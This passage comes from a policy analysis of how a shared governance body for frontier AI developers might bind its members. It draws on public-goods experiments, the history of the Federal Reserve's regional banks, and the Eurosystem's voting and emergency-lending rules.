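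Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes. The subjects may also have been bargaining. The same four people played together for 20 rounds, so rejecting an organisation of three was a way to press the fourth player to join next time. With either motive, a clause requiring all the major developers to join might be more credible than it is in Barrett's model.

However, in the version with the smaller multiplier, the refusals meant that groups formed an organisation in only 43 percent of rounds. When they failed, the average contribution was 4.2 points, about the same as the 5.0 in groups that had no chance to organise. Being able to organise still doubled contributions overall, to 10.6 points. With the larger multiplier, the improvement was small, from 12.4 to 14.1, and could have been due to chance.

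### How much a coalition demands of its members

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, placed 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten, which is closer to the number of companies that matter in frontier AI. Each additional point a player gave cost more than the one before. A selfish player would give 5 points, while the group would do best if everyone gave 50. Players decided whether to join without knowing who else would, and members could not call off the coalition after seeing how few had joined.

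| Rule | Average number of members | Average contribution per player | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition, everyone gives what they like | none | 12.3 | 21% |
| Members must give what is best for the coalition | 3.5 | 12.1 | 24% |
| Members must give half of that | 3.2 | 8.5 | 12% |
| Members propose minimums, and the lowest binds them all | 5.1 | 14.8 | 29% |
| The same, but all ten must take part | 10 | 22.1 | 47% |

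When members had to do what was best for the coalition as a whole, about three players joined, as theory predicted, and the coalition did little better than having none at all. Theory also predicted that halving the demand on members would double the membership to six, but halving it attracted nobody. More players joined when members could set the demand themselves, probably because each could keep it low after seeing how many had stayed out. The larger these coalitions were, the less they required members to serve their joint interest. A shared body may therefore not gain members simply by publishing undemanding rules if the candidates did not help write them.

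Groups did best when participation was compulsory but each player could veto any minimum contribution higher than the one they had proposed. Contributions rose with practice, and in the last five rounds groups secured 58 percent of the possible gain, compared with 12 percent with no coalition. Some groups stayed far below that because one or two players kept proposing low minimums. The later journal version, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), also finds voluntary coalitions less effective than forced participation.

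Dannenberg (2012), in *Coalition Formation and Voting in Public Goods Games*, compared voting rules inside voluntary coalitions. Coalitions that required unanimity were fairly large and asked members for moderate effort, while those that decided by majority asked for a great deal and attracted few members. The total benefit to the group did not differ significantly between the two. The low membership under majority voting agrees with the prediction of Alesina and colleagues that parties stay out of a union when they expect to dislike its later decisions.

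### Voting on how many must join

A minimum participation clause should help if players set the minimum sensibly. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, had 72 subjects in groups of six vote on how many members the clause should require. Players then decided one at a time whether to join, and could see whether their own decision would determine if the minimum was met. In the basic version, contributing cost a member 10 points and gave each of the six players 4.5 points.

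When all six contributions were useful, groups chose a clause requiring all six in 72 percent of rounds, and the full coalition usually formed. When the experimenters made every contribution after the third worthless, three members were enough, and each would still gain 3.5 points. But groups chose a clause requiring three in only 49 percent of rounds, and in 26 percent they required all six, although half of the contributions would be wasted. Coalitions of exactly three formed in 23 percent of rounds and coalitions of six in 18 percent.

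Even after a group had settled on a minimum of three members, the coalition formed only about half the time. Often a player whose signature would have completed it refused to sign, giving up 3.5 points and denying 13.5 to each of the three outsiders. Some of these players had voted for the minimum, apparently because they wanted three others to form the coalition. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), the journal version, describes the blocking as deliberate.

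This raises doubts about Harstad's proposal to let members with high costs stay out once enough others have joined. His rule makes the group richer, but so did the clause requiring three. However, McEvoy and colleagues' subjects had no good reason to excuse any particular player, because all the players in the basic version were alike. People may be more tolerant of an exemption for a company that can show complying would ruin it.

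In these experiments, members could not break their commitments. An earlier experiment by McEvoy and other co-authors, which Dannenberg and colleagues describe, let members break them and had members pay for an outside enforcer. Contributions fell, contrary to the theory. McEvoy's *Paying to Punish on a free ride* (2025) let members and outsiders pay to punish one another. Free-riding outsiders were just as likely as members to punish a member that broke its commitment. Outsiders profit when members keep their commitments, so they have a motive to punish violations. For the same reason, a developer outside a shared body might be quick to expose a member that skipped a test.

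### Rules that the group chose

Several of these results suggest that people accept a rule more readily if they had a say in it. This is hard to test because groups that choose a strict rule may simply contain more cooperative people. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this problem in an experiment with 276 Brown University students, who played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Two cooperators got 50 points each, and two defectors got 40 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 60 and the cooperator got 10.

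After ten rounds, groups of four voted on whether to adopt a fine that would cut the payoff of 60 to 48. The computer either counted the votes or ignored them and decided at random, and the players then learned which had happened. The experimenters could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, and who differed only in whether the fine came from the vote or from the random decision.

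Among those who had voted for the fine, 82 percent cooperated in the next round if the group had chosen it and 58 percent if the computer had imposed it. Among those who had voted against it, the figures were 41 and 42 percent. The vote made supporters more cooperative but at first had no effect on opponents. Opponents later cooperated more for a few rounds, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters. In a shared body that decides by majority, the outvoted developers are the ones who may not comply, and holding a vote may do little to change that.

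A follow-up paper, *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the result by applying another method to the same data. It found no such effect in a different experiment, where people's pay for a task did not depend on anyone else's effort. The benefit of choosing a rule may therefore be limited to cases where people depend on one another, as developers would if they agreed to hold back together.

Groups also choose badly. Forty-seven percent of the Brown students voted against a fine that would have made lasting cooperation possible. Dannenberg and Gallier find that cooperation tends to be higher under chosen rules than imposed ones, but that many groups never adopt a rule and then do poorly. They therefore do not conclude that letting people choose is better than imposing a rule from outside.

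### From students to companies

The Magdeburg students earned about €11 each and the Amsterdam subjects about €24, so they lost little money by rejecting an agreement out of spite. A company might think harder before rejecting a profitable agreement because a rival had stayed out. Kosfeld and colleagues' data are consistent with this, since three willing players went ahead 37 percent of the time when the pot was more productive and 23 percent when it was less so. However, a developer whose rival stays out can also lose customers to that rival, a risk the students did not face. Companies may therefore refuse partial agreements for commercial reasons even if they don't care about fairness.

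The players were also equal, or nearly so. McEvoy and colleagues ran versions in which half the group got 5 points from each contribution and the other half got 4, and people behaved much the same. That gap is very small compared with the one between a developer with the leading model and one two generations behind. None of these experiments shows what happens when one player's contribution matters more than everyone else's combined.

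In Kosfeld and colleagues' main experiment, members could not cheat because the computer collected their contributions. In a further test with 52 subjects, Kosfeld and colleagues let members choose how much to contribute and punished anyone who gave less than everything. Players learned more slowly but otherwise behaved as in the main experiment. However, every cheat was punished and no honest member was, whereas an inspector looking for a hidden training run could miss a cheat or penalize an honest member.

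Subjects also had many rounds to learn. Most of the players in the Gürerk experiment began in the group without sanctions and moved only after seeing the results. In Amsterdam, four willing players approved their organisation 69 percent of the time overall, but 94 percent of the time in the last five rounds. Dannenberg and Gallier list a lack of chances to learn among the main barriers to adopting good rules, along with the cost of the rules and any remaining rewards for free riding. Developers that expect the race to end within a few models would have only a few rounds to learn.

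Finally, the subjects could do only what their screens offered. They had no investors to answer to and no lawyers to dispute what counted as a contribution, sue over a punishment, or warn that the agreement itself might be illegal.

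## The US regional Reserve Banks: from consent to command, 1914 to 1980

For the US Federal Reserve System's first two decades, its twelve regional Reserve Banks could refuse to carry out a common decision, but since 1936 they have been required to comply. The banks kept much the same legal structure throughout, so their history comes closer than most to isolating the effect of binding power. The comparison is still poor, because the Great Depression occurred in the middle of the period.

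Congress created the Federal Reserve System in 1913 as a compromise between people who feared Wall Street and people who feared Washington. Each Reserve Bank served the member commercial banks in its region, which owned its stock and elected six of its nine directors. A Federal Reserve Board in Washington oversaw all twelve Reserve Banks, but the law left its powers vague.

Congress had hardly thought about when the Reserve Banks should buy and sell government securities, the decision that later mattered most. When a Reserve Bank buys a government bond, the money it pays ends up in commercial banks, which can then lend more. When it sells one, it takes money out of those banks. *Should the Federal Open Market Committee Be Abolished or Changed?* (Hackley, 1971) traces five changes in the rules for this decision.

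| In force from | Who sat on the common body | What it could do | Could a Reserve Bank decline to take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | There was none | Nothing | Each bank decided for itself |
| May 1922 | Four, later five, heads of Reserve Banks | Place the banks' orders and, from October, recommend policy | Yes |
| April 1923 | Five heads, under the Board's supervision | Recommend | Yes |
| March 1930 | A representative of each of the twelve banks | Recommend | Yes |
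| June 1933 | One member chosen by each bank | Recommend, subject to the Board's approval | Yes, by written notice |
| March 1936 | Seven Board members and five representatives of the banks | Decide | No |

### Buying separately, then together

In December 1914 the Board authorised the Reserve Banks to buy government bonds "within the limits of prudence, as they might see fit". They bought few until 1921 and 1922. By then commercial banks had repaid much of their wartime borrowing, and the Reserve Banks needed another source of interest to cover their expenses.

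The Reserve Banks' purchases interfered with one another. If the Reserve Bank of Kansas City bought $10 million of securities, it usually bought them from a broker in New York, who deposited the money in a New York bank. The same amount of gold then moved from Kansas City to New York through the fund in which the Reserve Banks settled their debts. The New York bank used the money to pay off a loan from the Reserve Bank of New York, which lost the interest that Kansas City had gained. The twelve Reserve Banks together earned no more than before, and the Treasury complained that their orders were disturbing the market for its bonds.

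In May 1922 the heads of the Reserve Banks set up a committee to place all the Banks' orders through one channel. They did so voluntarily, because they all lost by bidding against one another. In October they also asked the committee to recommend when to buy and sell. This was harder, because a recommendation might go against a bank's own interest.

The Board did not want the banks to control such a powerful tool by themselves. In *Reflections on the Early Development of Open Market Policy*, Burgess, who later managed the banks' common account, recalled a stormy session in March 1923, after which the Board took over the committee. From then on, the committee proposed purchases and the Board approved or rejected them. A formula divided the securities among the twelve banks, and each bank's directors voted on whether to take their share. A bank could also keep a separate portfolio and trade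 on its own. Burgess thought that the banks sometimes used these freedoms in ways that undermined unity.

Consent was enough for two large operations. The common account bought $510 million of securities between December 1923 and September 1924, and another $230 million in late 1927. Hackley reports that the banks usually followed the committee's recommendations. Benjamin Strong, the head of the New York bank, was a strong leader. Also, Burgess points out that the banks held so much gold in the early 1920s that they could largely decide policy without worrying about their reserves. Participation required little of them, and Barrett's models also predict that voluntary agreements are easiest to sustain when they require little of their members.

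### Chicago's discount rate in 1927

The discount rate is the interest rate at which a Reserve Bank lends to commercial banks. Each Reserve Bank set its own, subject to the "review and determination" of the Board, but the Reserve Banks and the Board soon disagreed about what those words meant. Anderson (1965), in *A Half-Century of Federal Reserve Policymaking, 1914-1964*, found that in January 1915 most heads of the Reserve Banks thought the rate was theirs to set. Several said that their directors resented even suggestions from Washington. In 1919 the US Attorney General gave his opinion that the Board could decide what rate a Reserve Bank should charge and require the bank to charge it.

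The Board used this power in 1927. That July, Strong met the heads of the British, French and German central banks, then pressed for lower American interest rates, partly to help Britain stay on the gold standard. The other Reserve Banks cut their discount rates, but Chicago refused because it expected cheap credit to encourage inflation or speculation. Chicago cut its rate only when the Board ordered it to, according to *National Monetary Policy by Regional Design* (Wheelock, 1997).

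Chicago may have had the better argument. Bordo and Prescott (2019), in *Federal Reserve Structure, Economic Ideas, and Monetary and Financial Policy*, note that Adolph Miller, an economist on the Board, later blamed Strong's policy for the stock market boom that preceded the Depression. Burgess remembered Strong's reasons more kindly. Farm prices had collapsed, and banks in farming areas were failing throughout the decade. The order gave the country a uniform rate, but people involved in the decision still disagreed years later about whether that rate was right.

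The Board had no such power over securities. Miller told senators in 1935 that it could stop every purchase by refusing to issue regulations, but could not order a bank to buy or sell. Kohn, Mattingly and colleagues (1991) read the early law the same way in *Discount rate and Open Market Operations*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. The twelve banks were therefore bound by the Board on one decision, but their participation in securities trades was voluntary.

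Even where the Board had authority, it could use that authority to obstruct the Reserve Banks. In 1929 the New York Reserve Bank wanted to restrain the stock market by raising its discount rate. The Board preferred to press banks not to lend to speculators, and rejected the increase ten times. It finally agreed in early summer, which Bordo and Prescott think was too late.

### The purchases of 1930 to 1932

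Several banks outside the committee of five disliked its decisions and resented New York's influence over it. In March 1930 the committee was replaced by the Open Market Policy Conference, which gave every Reserve Bank a seat. Each bank kept the right to stay out of any purchase. Strong had died in 1928, and his successor, George Harrison, could not persuade the others to follow him. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz wrote in their 1963 history of American money that the twelve members "came instructed by their directors", whereas the earlier five had been ready to follow New York.

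Between 1930 and 1933, prices and the money supply both fell by a third, and thousands of banks failed. Large purchases of securities would have put money back into the banks, but a Reserve Bank that bought them lost gold as the money it spent soon reached other regions. It had to limit this loss because the law required it to hold gold worth at least 40 percent of the notes it had issued and 35 percent of its deposits. A Reserve Bank could free ride by staying out, since it kept its gold and its region still benefited if the others' purchases revived the economy.

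Wheelock cites the historian Lester Chandler, who found that the Reserve Banks were reluctant to give up control over their own assets. They were especially reluctant in late 1931, when gold flowed abroad and left some Reserve Banks with far more of it than others.

Yet in the first years of the Depression, most of the Reserve Banks opposed New York's proposals outright, so the right to refuse was probably not the main obstacle. A law binding all twelve banks to the majority's view would have required New York to do less.

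In the spring of 1932, under pressure from Congress, the system finally began buying government securities on a massive scale. Bordo and Prescott report that the economy responded quickly. Some Reserve Bank heads then began to worry that their gold was falling towards the legal minimum, while others, along with the Board, feared speculation and inflation. The purchases stopped once Congress went into recess.

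How much a binding rule would have helped depends on why the programme stopped. If the main worry was gold, requiring the twelve banks to share it might have kept the programme going. If it was inflation, a central committee with the same worry would have stopped too. *Monetary Policy, Loan Liquidation, and Industrial Conflict* offers a third explanation, that the Federal Reserve acted to protect the profits of private banks. A binding rule would not have removed that motive either.

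### New York's gold in March 1933

The last panic of the Depression hit the New York Reserve Bank hardest. One explanation is that people expected the incoming president, Franklin Roosevelt, to take the dollar off gold, and wanted to withdraw their gold first. Between 1 February and 8 March the New York bank lost 61 percent of its gold, while the whole system lost 18 percent. If New York's reserves fell below the legal minimum, it would have to stop lending to banks in trouble.

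New York asked Chicago, which had plenty of gold, for help, and Chicago refused. Bordo and Prescott write that New York asked for a temporary loan of gold, while Wheelock writes that it asked Chicago to buy some of New York's government securities. Either would have moved gold to New York.

The Board could have overruled Chicago. Section 11 of the Federal Reserve Act let it require one Reserve Bank to lend to another, at an interest rate the Board set, if at least five Board members agreed. The lender would take over some of the borrower's loans to commercial banks. The Reserve Banks had known about such loans from the beginning. Anderson records that in 1915 their heads disagreed about whether a bank in need should apply to the Board or go directly to the lender.

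But the Board declined to compel Chicago until 7 March. It then ordered five Reserve Banks to lend to New York and suspended the gold requirements for all twelve. By then Roosevelt had taken office and temporarily closed the country's banks.

The March 1933 crisis is therefore weaker evidence for binding power than it first appears. Chicago's refusal made the crisis worse, but the law already provided a remedy, and the people entitled to use it hesitated. A compute body with the power to move chips from one developer to another in an emergency might hesitate too. Chicago could not be sure whether it would need the gold itself in the same panic, and a developer could be equally unsure about its chips.

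### What Congress removed in 1935

Congress first put the voluntary arrangement into law. The Banking Act of June 1933 added section 12A to the Federal Reserve Act, creating a Federal Open Market Committee with one member from each Reserve Bank. Paragraph (b) forbade a Reserve Bank to "engage in" open-market operations (buying and selling securities on the market) except under the Board's regulations. Under paragraph (d), a Reserve Bank that decided not to take part in an approved operation had to notify the committee's chairman within thirty days and send the Board a copy of the notice, but it did not have to give a reason.

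Marriner Eccles, whom Roosevelt had chosen to head the Board, attacked this arrangement before Congress in 1935. The committee could only propose a policy, the Board could only approve it, and the twelve banks' 108 directors, spread across the country, could then refuse to carry it out. Eccles thought this process was better suited to delay and obstruction than to action. Henry Steagall, the chairman of the House banking committee, went further and said that one bank could nullify a policy that the Board and the other eleven had approved. He was exaggerating, since the eleven could go ahead without it if they took on its share of the purchases.

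The Banking Act of August 1935 deleted paragraph (d) and rewrote paragraph (b). Under the present text, in the Federal Reserve's *Section 12A. Federal Open Market Committee*, no Reserve Bank may "engage or decline to engage" in open-market operations except as the committee directs. The added words "or decline to engage" ended the banks' right to refuse. The Act also replaced the committee's members with seven from the Board and five from the banks, and their decisions no longer needed anyone else's approval. Burgess adds that the banks lost the right to hold separate portfolios.

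Eccles had wanted the Board alone to decide. Senator Carter Glass, who had helped write the original Act, saw no need for any change. If there had to be one, he wanted the banks to have the majority, since the committee would be using their money. The seven-to-five split was a compromise that Glass defended without much enthusiasm.

Other opponents feared what a government could do with the new power. Representative Hollister warned that if the Treasury gained enough influence over the Board, it could make the Reserve Banks buy government debt long after any prudent banker would have stopped. Something like this happened during the Second World War, when the Federal Reserve held down interest rates on government debt to help finance the war. The Treasury then resisted a return to independent policy until 1951. But Bordo and Prescott point out that the Federal Reserve had also helped the Treasury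 in the First World War, when the Reserve Banks were much more independent. The 1935 Act may therefore have made little difference to how the Federal Reserve behaved in wartime.

### Bad structure or bad ideas

Eichengreen (1991), in *Designing a Central Bank for Europe*, used the early Federal Reserve as a warning to the countries planning a common European currency. As Wheelock summarises his argument, Reserve Bank officials cared about economic stability, but each bank also competed for gold and wanted to hold more than it needed. Together the banks bought fewer securities than they would have if they had cooperated, or if a single board had decided for all.

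The European plan included a middle stage in which national central banks would keep their formal independence while preparing for a common policy. Eichengreen thought this stage could be unstable and suggested going straight from national to central control. He also wanted more thought about how members would vote and settle disputes. The Europeans went through the middle stage anyway before binding their central banks to common decisions. The Hassabis plan for AI testing has a comparable voluntary stage.

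Friedman and Schwartz also blamed the structure, but for a different reason. They thought twelve equals from distant cities would agree much more easily on inaction than on bold action for which they would have to take responsibility. In Eichengreen's account, all the members would gain from action but each holds back to protect its own gold, and making decisions binding solves that problem. But if the members can't agree on what to do, as Friedman and Schwartz argued, a binding vote would not help unless the committee also became smaller or better led.

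Mark Toma, another economist whom Wheelock discusses, thinks the system bought too few securities because it had already centralised too much. In the early 1920s a bank that was short of income could buy securities. After 1930 it had much less room to buy on its own, so no bank had a reason to press for purchases. Toma's model assumes the banks cared only about income, which Wheelock finds hard to reconcile with the evidence that officials wanted a stable economy.

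Karl Brunner and Allan Meltzer blame doctrine. Federal Reserve officials judged whether money was plentiful by looking at market interest rates and at how much commercial banks were borrowing from the Reserve Banks. Both were low in the early 1930s, so the officials believed they had already done enough. But when prices are falling by 10 percent a year, a loan at 2 percent costs the borrower about 12 percent in real terms. Strong had relied on the same indicators in the 1920s, so Brunner and Meltzer doubt that his death or the enlarged committee changed policy much. Elmus Wicker reached a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that the Federal Reserve had always put the gold standard first and had kept money tight in 1920 and 1921 for that reason.

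Wheelock's best evidence comes from the years after 1935. In the 1960s and 1970s, a much more centralised Federal Reserve still judged its policy by interest rates and bank borrowing. Because rates were rising, many officials thought policy was tight, even as the money supply grew rapidly and inflation climbed. Officials made the same mistake as before, in the opposite direction, even though Congress had changed the structure.

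Even so, Wheelock accepts that divided control of gold and a weak Board made policy too tight during the Depression, especially in the banking crises of 1931 and 1933. Doctrine explains why most of the Reserve Banks did not want to buy securities, but their freedom to refuse better explains why New York could not get help from Chicago, and perhaps why the purchases of 1932 ended so soon.

The 1935 Act probably would not have done much good even if Congress had passed it five years earlier, because it would have put the Board in charge. In November 1929, weeks after the stock market crash, that Board had blocked Harrison's request to ease credit further. Similarly, if a shared body bound every AI developer to a badly designed test, they would all comply and miss the same danger.

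### Two halves of Mississippi

The border between the Atlanta and St. Louis districts ran through the middle of Mississippi. Banks on either side worked under the same state laws and in similar cotton-growing counties but dealt with different Reserve Banks. Richardson and Troost (2009), in *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression*, used this division to test whether a Reserve Bank's policy made any difference.

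The Atlanta Reserve Bank believed in lending freely during a panic, so that a sound bank would not fail just because its depositors all wanted their money at once. It had done so in four panics before 1930, rushing cash to the area and helping member banks lend to smaller country banks. The St. Louis Reserve Bank believed that credit should shrink when business did. It limited its lending in panics and demanded about two dollars of the borrower's safest assets as security for each dollar it lent. Both policies predated the Depression, and neither bank had designed its policy with Mississippi in mind.

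In the autumn of 1930, depositors across Mississippi suddenly lost confidence in the banks and withdrew their money. The number of banks in each half of the state then changed as follows.

| July of | Banks in the Atlanta half | Banks in the St. Louis half |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 141 | 169 |
| 1930 | 127 | 167 |
| 1931 | 114 | 136 |
| 1933 | 97 | 115 |

In the year that included the panic, the Atlanta half lost 10 percent of its banks and the St. Louis half lost 19 percent. Over all four years, however, the losses were almost equal, at 31 and 32 percent. These totals do not refute Richardson and Troost, because St. Louis gave up its opposition to intervention in July 1931 and began to lend more freely, so the two halves no longer had opposite policies. The counts also mix failures with mergers. Richardson and Troost followed individual banks and allowed for differences between them. They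 concluded that banks in the Atlanta half survived at higher rates and kept lending more, and that trade there shrank less and recovered earlier.

If a single board had set lending policy for the whole country in 1930, it would probably have chosen a policy closer to St. Louis's, since many in the system shared that doctrine. Regional autonomy let Atlanta follow a better policy, but it also left St. Louis free to follow a worse one, and banks in northern Mississippi could not choose which Reserve Bank they dealt with. Atlanta's policy did gain some influence. Roosevelt noticed the bank's support for monetary expansion and appointed its head, Eugene Black, to lead the Federal Reserve Board.

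The Mississippi comparison concerns loans to troubled banks, and the effects of those loans were largely local. Securities purchases sent money all over the country, so a region that refused to buy could still benefit from the purchases of the others. Regional autonomy is therefore easier to defend for lending than for securities purchases. Similarly, several AI developers could test for the same dangerous skill in different ways and learn which test worked best, but a limit on training compute does little good unless most developers observe it.

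### Carrying out a policy and arguing against it

The banks could still object after the 1935 Act took away their right to refuse. In 1953 the Open Market Committee decided to trade only in short-term government securities. Allan Sproul, the president of the New York bank, strongly disagreed, and that June he got the decision rescinded by five votes to four at a meeting that only four Board members attended. The committee restored it at the next meeting by nine votes to two. The New York bank traded for the whole system, so it had to carry out a policy that its own president had voted against.

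Bordo and Prescott argue that this arrangement improved policy in the long run. The Reserve Banks had their own directors and research staffs, and from the 1960s they brought in ideas that many in Washington resisted, such as paying more attention to money supply growth. Some of those ideas helped the Federal Reserve bring inflation under control in the 1980s. Wheelock makes much the same argument, but concedes that he found few cases after 1935 in which Reserve Bank presidents changed policy directly. Both Wheelock and Prescott were partly praising their own employers, since Wheelock worked for the St. Louis Reserve Bank and Prescott for Cleveland's.

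### The members that left

The twelve Reserve Banks could not leave the system, but many of the commercial banks they served could. National banks, which had federal charters, had to be members, while state-chartered banks could choose whether to belong.

Banks were slow to volunteer for anything that cost them income. In 1915 the Chicago Reserve Bank offered its members a scheme for clearing one another's checks without the usual fees. Many banks depended on those fees, and only 114 of 980 members signed up in the one year the scheme was voluntary, according to the Chicago Fed's history. Congress lowered the system's reserve requirements in 1917, partly to attract more state-chartered banks, but Richardson and Troost's figures for Mississippi in 1929 imply that hardly any of the state's roughly 275 state-chartered banks had joined.

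Reserve requirements were the main cost of membership. A member had to keep reserves equal to a share of its deposits at its Reserve Bank, which paid no interest on those reserves. In return it could clear checks through the Federal Reserve, borrow from it, and collect a fixed dividend of 6 percent on its Reserve Bank stock. While interest rates were low, many banks accepted this. But when a bank could earn 10 percent elsewhere, every $10 million of required reserves cost it $1 million a year in lost interest. Many states let nonmember banks hold reserves in a form that earned interest, and a small bank could buy check clearing from a larger commercial bank.

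In the 1970s market interest rates also rose above the 6 percent dividend, which Bordo and Prescott count among the factors in banks' decisions about membership. National banks could leave too, by exchanging their federal charter for a state one, so their compulsory membership was partly a choice. Members' share of commercial bank deposits fell from roughly 80 percent in 1970 to roughly 70 percent by the end of the decade.

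These banks left because the benefits reserved for members were no longer worth what membership cost, not over any particular decision. They had no vote on monetary policy to give up by leaving. Their departure made it harder for the Federal Reserve to control the money supply, because its requirements covered a shrinking part of the banking system.

The Monetary Control Act of 1980 extended the Federal Reserve's reserve requirements to non-member banks and other institutions that take deposits, and it opened the Federal Reserve's services to all of them. State-chartered banks can still decline membership, but doing so no longer exempts them from the requirements.

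A legislature could treat AI testing the same way. Developers could stay out of the body that writes the tests, but all of them would have to pass the tests before selling a model. Unlike the banks, though, some developers are beyond the reach of American law.

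## Central banks shared by several countries

Congress could end the Reserve Banks' right to refuse because American law applied to all twelve. Countries that share a currency have no common government above them, so a joint central bank has only the powers they give it by treaty. A shared AI body with members in the United States, Europe and China would be in much the same position. The euro countries gave their central authority wide powers, while the former Soviet republics that kept the rouble in 1992 gave theirs almost none, and their currency union collapsed within two years.

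### How the Eurosystem binds its members

The Eurosystem consists of the European Central Bank (ECB) in Frankfurt and the national central banks of the 21 countries that use the euro. Its highest body is the Governing Council, which consists of the 21 national governors and the six members of the ECB's Executive Board. The leaders of the European Union's member states appoint the board members for eight years, while each country appoints its own governor.

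The Council sets interest rates for the whole euro area, and the Executive Board instructs the national central banks, which do much of the actual lending and bond buying. The European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016) requires the national banks to "act in accordance with the guidelines and instructions of the ECB". If a national bank does not comply, the ECB hears its side and sends it a formal opinion with a deadline. If the bank still does not comply, the ECB can take it to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

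Governors may not take instructions from their own governments. Their terms last at least five years, and a government may remove a governor only if they commit serious misconduct or no longer meet the conditions of the job. Without this protection, a government could control its governor's vote by threatening dismissal.

Until the end of 2014, every national governor voted at every meeting of the European Central Bank's Governing Council. Since then, only 15 governors have had a vote each month, along with the six board members. Baez Seara and Deyanova (2026) explain in *A new member at the table* how the votes have rotated since Bulgaria joined the euro area on 1 January 2026. The five largest countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands) share four votes, and the other 16 share 11. If one more country joins, the statute requires a third group.

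| Group | Governors | Votes | Share of months in which each governor votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **21 countries (2026)** | | | |
| Five largest | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| All others | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| **22 countries** | | | |
| Five largest | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Middle group | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Smallest | 6 | 3 | 50% |

Governors without a vote still attend and speak. Baez Seara and Deyanova think this may matter as much as voting, since the Council normally works by consensus. When it does vote, a simple majority is usually enough, and the ECB's president breaks ties.

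A country's size therefore affects how often its governor votes, but not how much each vote counts. Germany's central bank holds about a quarter of the ECB's paid-up capital and Bulgaria's holds a little over 1 percent, yet in a month when both governors vote on interest rates, their votes have equal weight. But for decisions on the ECB's capital, its profits and losses, and the transfer of reserves to it, the ECB weights votes by capital share, and the board members have no vote. A country's capital share is the average of its shares of the European Union's population and economic output, and the ECB recalculates it every five years.

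The split makes sense if governors are supposed to judge what the whole area needs. Weighted votes on interest rates would encourage them to act as delegates for their countries, and small countries would have had little reason to give up their currencies if two or three large countries controlled the council. But the central banks share profits and losses in proportion to capital, so votes on those matters give more weight to the banks that could lose more.

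An AI body could make the same distinction, with equal votes on how to test a model and weighted votes on how to spend members' money. But equal votes work in the Eurosystem partly because governors do not answer to their governments. The head of a frontier developer answers to its investors, and would probably vote for tests that the company's next model could pass. Impartial voting would require voters with fixed terms whom the companies could not dismiss.

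These arrangements are also hard to correct. To change the voting rules, the member states' leaders must agree unanimously, and every country must then approve the change. A body that tests AI models every few months could not put its test methods into a treaty like this, though it could include its voting rules.

### Emergency loans to banks

National central banks keep some discretion, most importantly over emergency loans. If depositors are withdrawing their money from a bank in Athens, the Bank of Greece can lend to it outside the common monetary policy. It can create the euros it lends, so it does not need another member's reserves, unlike the New York Fed, which needed the Chicago Fed's in March 1933. The ECB's *Agreement on emergency liquidity assistance* (2024) leaves the decision and the risk of loss with the national central bank, but gives the other central banks more control as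 the loans grow.

For a small loan, the national bank only has to send the ECB the details within two business days of making it. If it expects to lend more than €500 million to one banking group, it must inform the Executive Board beforehand. Above €2 billion, the Executive Board decides whether the loan might interfere with the common monetary policy. If the Board sees such a risk, it asks the Governing Council to take a position, and the Council has 24 hours from the national bank's notification to prohibit the loan. In an emergency, the national bank may lend overnight while it waits.

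The Council can prohibit a national central bank's emergency lending only by a two-thirds majority. With all 21 votes cast, that takes 14 votes, while 11 are enough to raise interest rates for the entire euro area. A national central bank can therefore go ahead if eight voting members are unwilling to stop it. Lending for more than 12 months, however, needs the Council's non-objection, and the governor then has to justify it every month.

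The agreement also excludes insolvent banks, because rescuing them is the government's job and European law forbids central banks to finance governments. Borrowers pay a penalty rate, normally at least one percentage point above what the Eurosystem charges for ordinary overnight loans.

These loans can be very large. Yale New Bagehot's *Greece* puts emergency lending to Greek banks at €124 billion in May 2012 and €87 billion at a second peak in June 2015. The Bank of Greece formally carried the risk, but it could hardly have absorbed large losses on these loans by itself.

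The ECB's *Statement on New York Times articles* (2014), a response to reports questioning its role in emergency lending in Cyprus, says that the ECB neither provides nor approves such loans and can only object to them. This is legally correct but understates the effect an objection can have. In March 2013 the Governing Council announced that it would allow the lending in Cyprus to continue beyond 25 March only if the country had a rescue programme, and Cyprus agreed to one on 25 March. In June 2015 the Council declined to raise the limit on emergency lending to Greek banks, and the Greek government closed the banks.

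A shared body that tests AI models could copy the two-thirds rule. A national evaluator that suspected a danger could immediately delay a model's release in its own country, and the shared body could overrule it only by a two-thirds vote. The body's members would be bound by the common tests but could add their own precautions.

### Latvia's suspended governor

In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office arrested the governor of the country's central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, on suspicion of taking a bribe to help a private bank. After releasing him, it barred him from his duties and from leaving Latvia without permission, which kept him away from the ECB Governing Council's meetings in Frankfurt. Rimšēvičs and the ECB both brought cases before the Court of Justice.

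Latvia argued that it had suspended the governor only temporarily, for a criminal investigation, and that an equally independent deputy could do his job. Smits (2020), in *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*, explains why the judges disagreed. Even a temporary suspension puts pressure on a governor, especially if the authorities can lift it depending on how he behaves. Latvian law allowed the suspension to last 22 months, possibly until the end of his term. If the rule covered only permanent dismissals, a government could avoid it with a series of temporary ones.

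In February 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled Latvia's suspension of Rimšēvičs. According to *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019), the court considered only whether Latvia had enough evidence of serious misconduct to justify removing him, not whether he was guilty. Latvia supplied no such evidence, either with its written arguments or in the documents it sent later at the request of the court's president.

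This was the first case under the rule. Normally the court declares that a country has broken European law, and the country then has to correct the breach. The ECB had asked for such a declaration, and the court's legal adviser had recommended one. The judges thought a declaration would leave the governor's protection to the authorities that had suspended him, so they cancelled the Latvian decision themselves.

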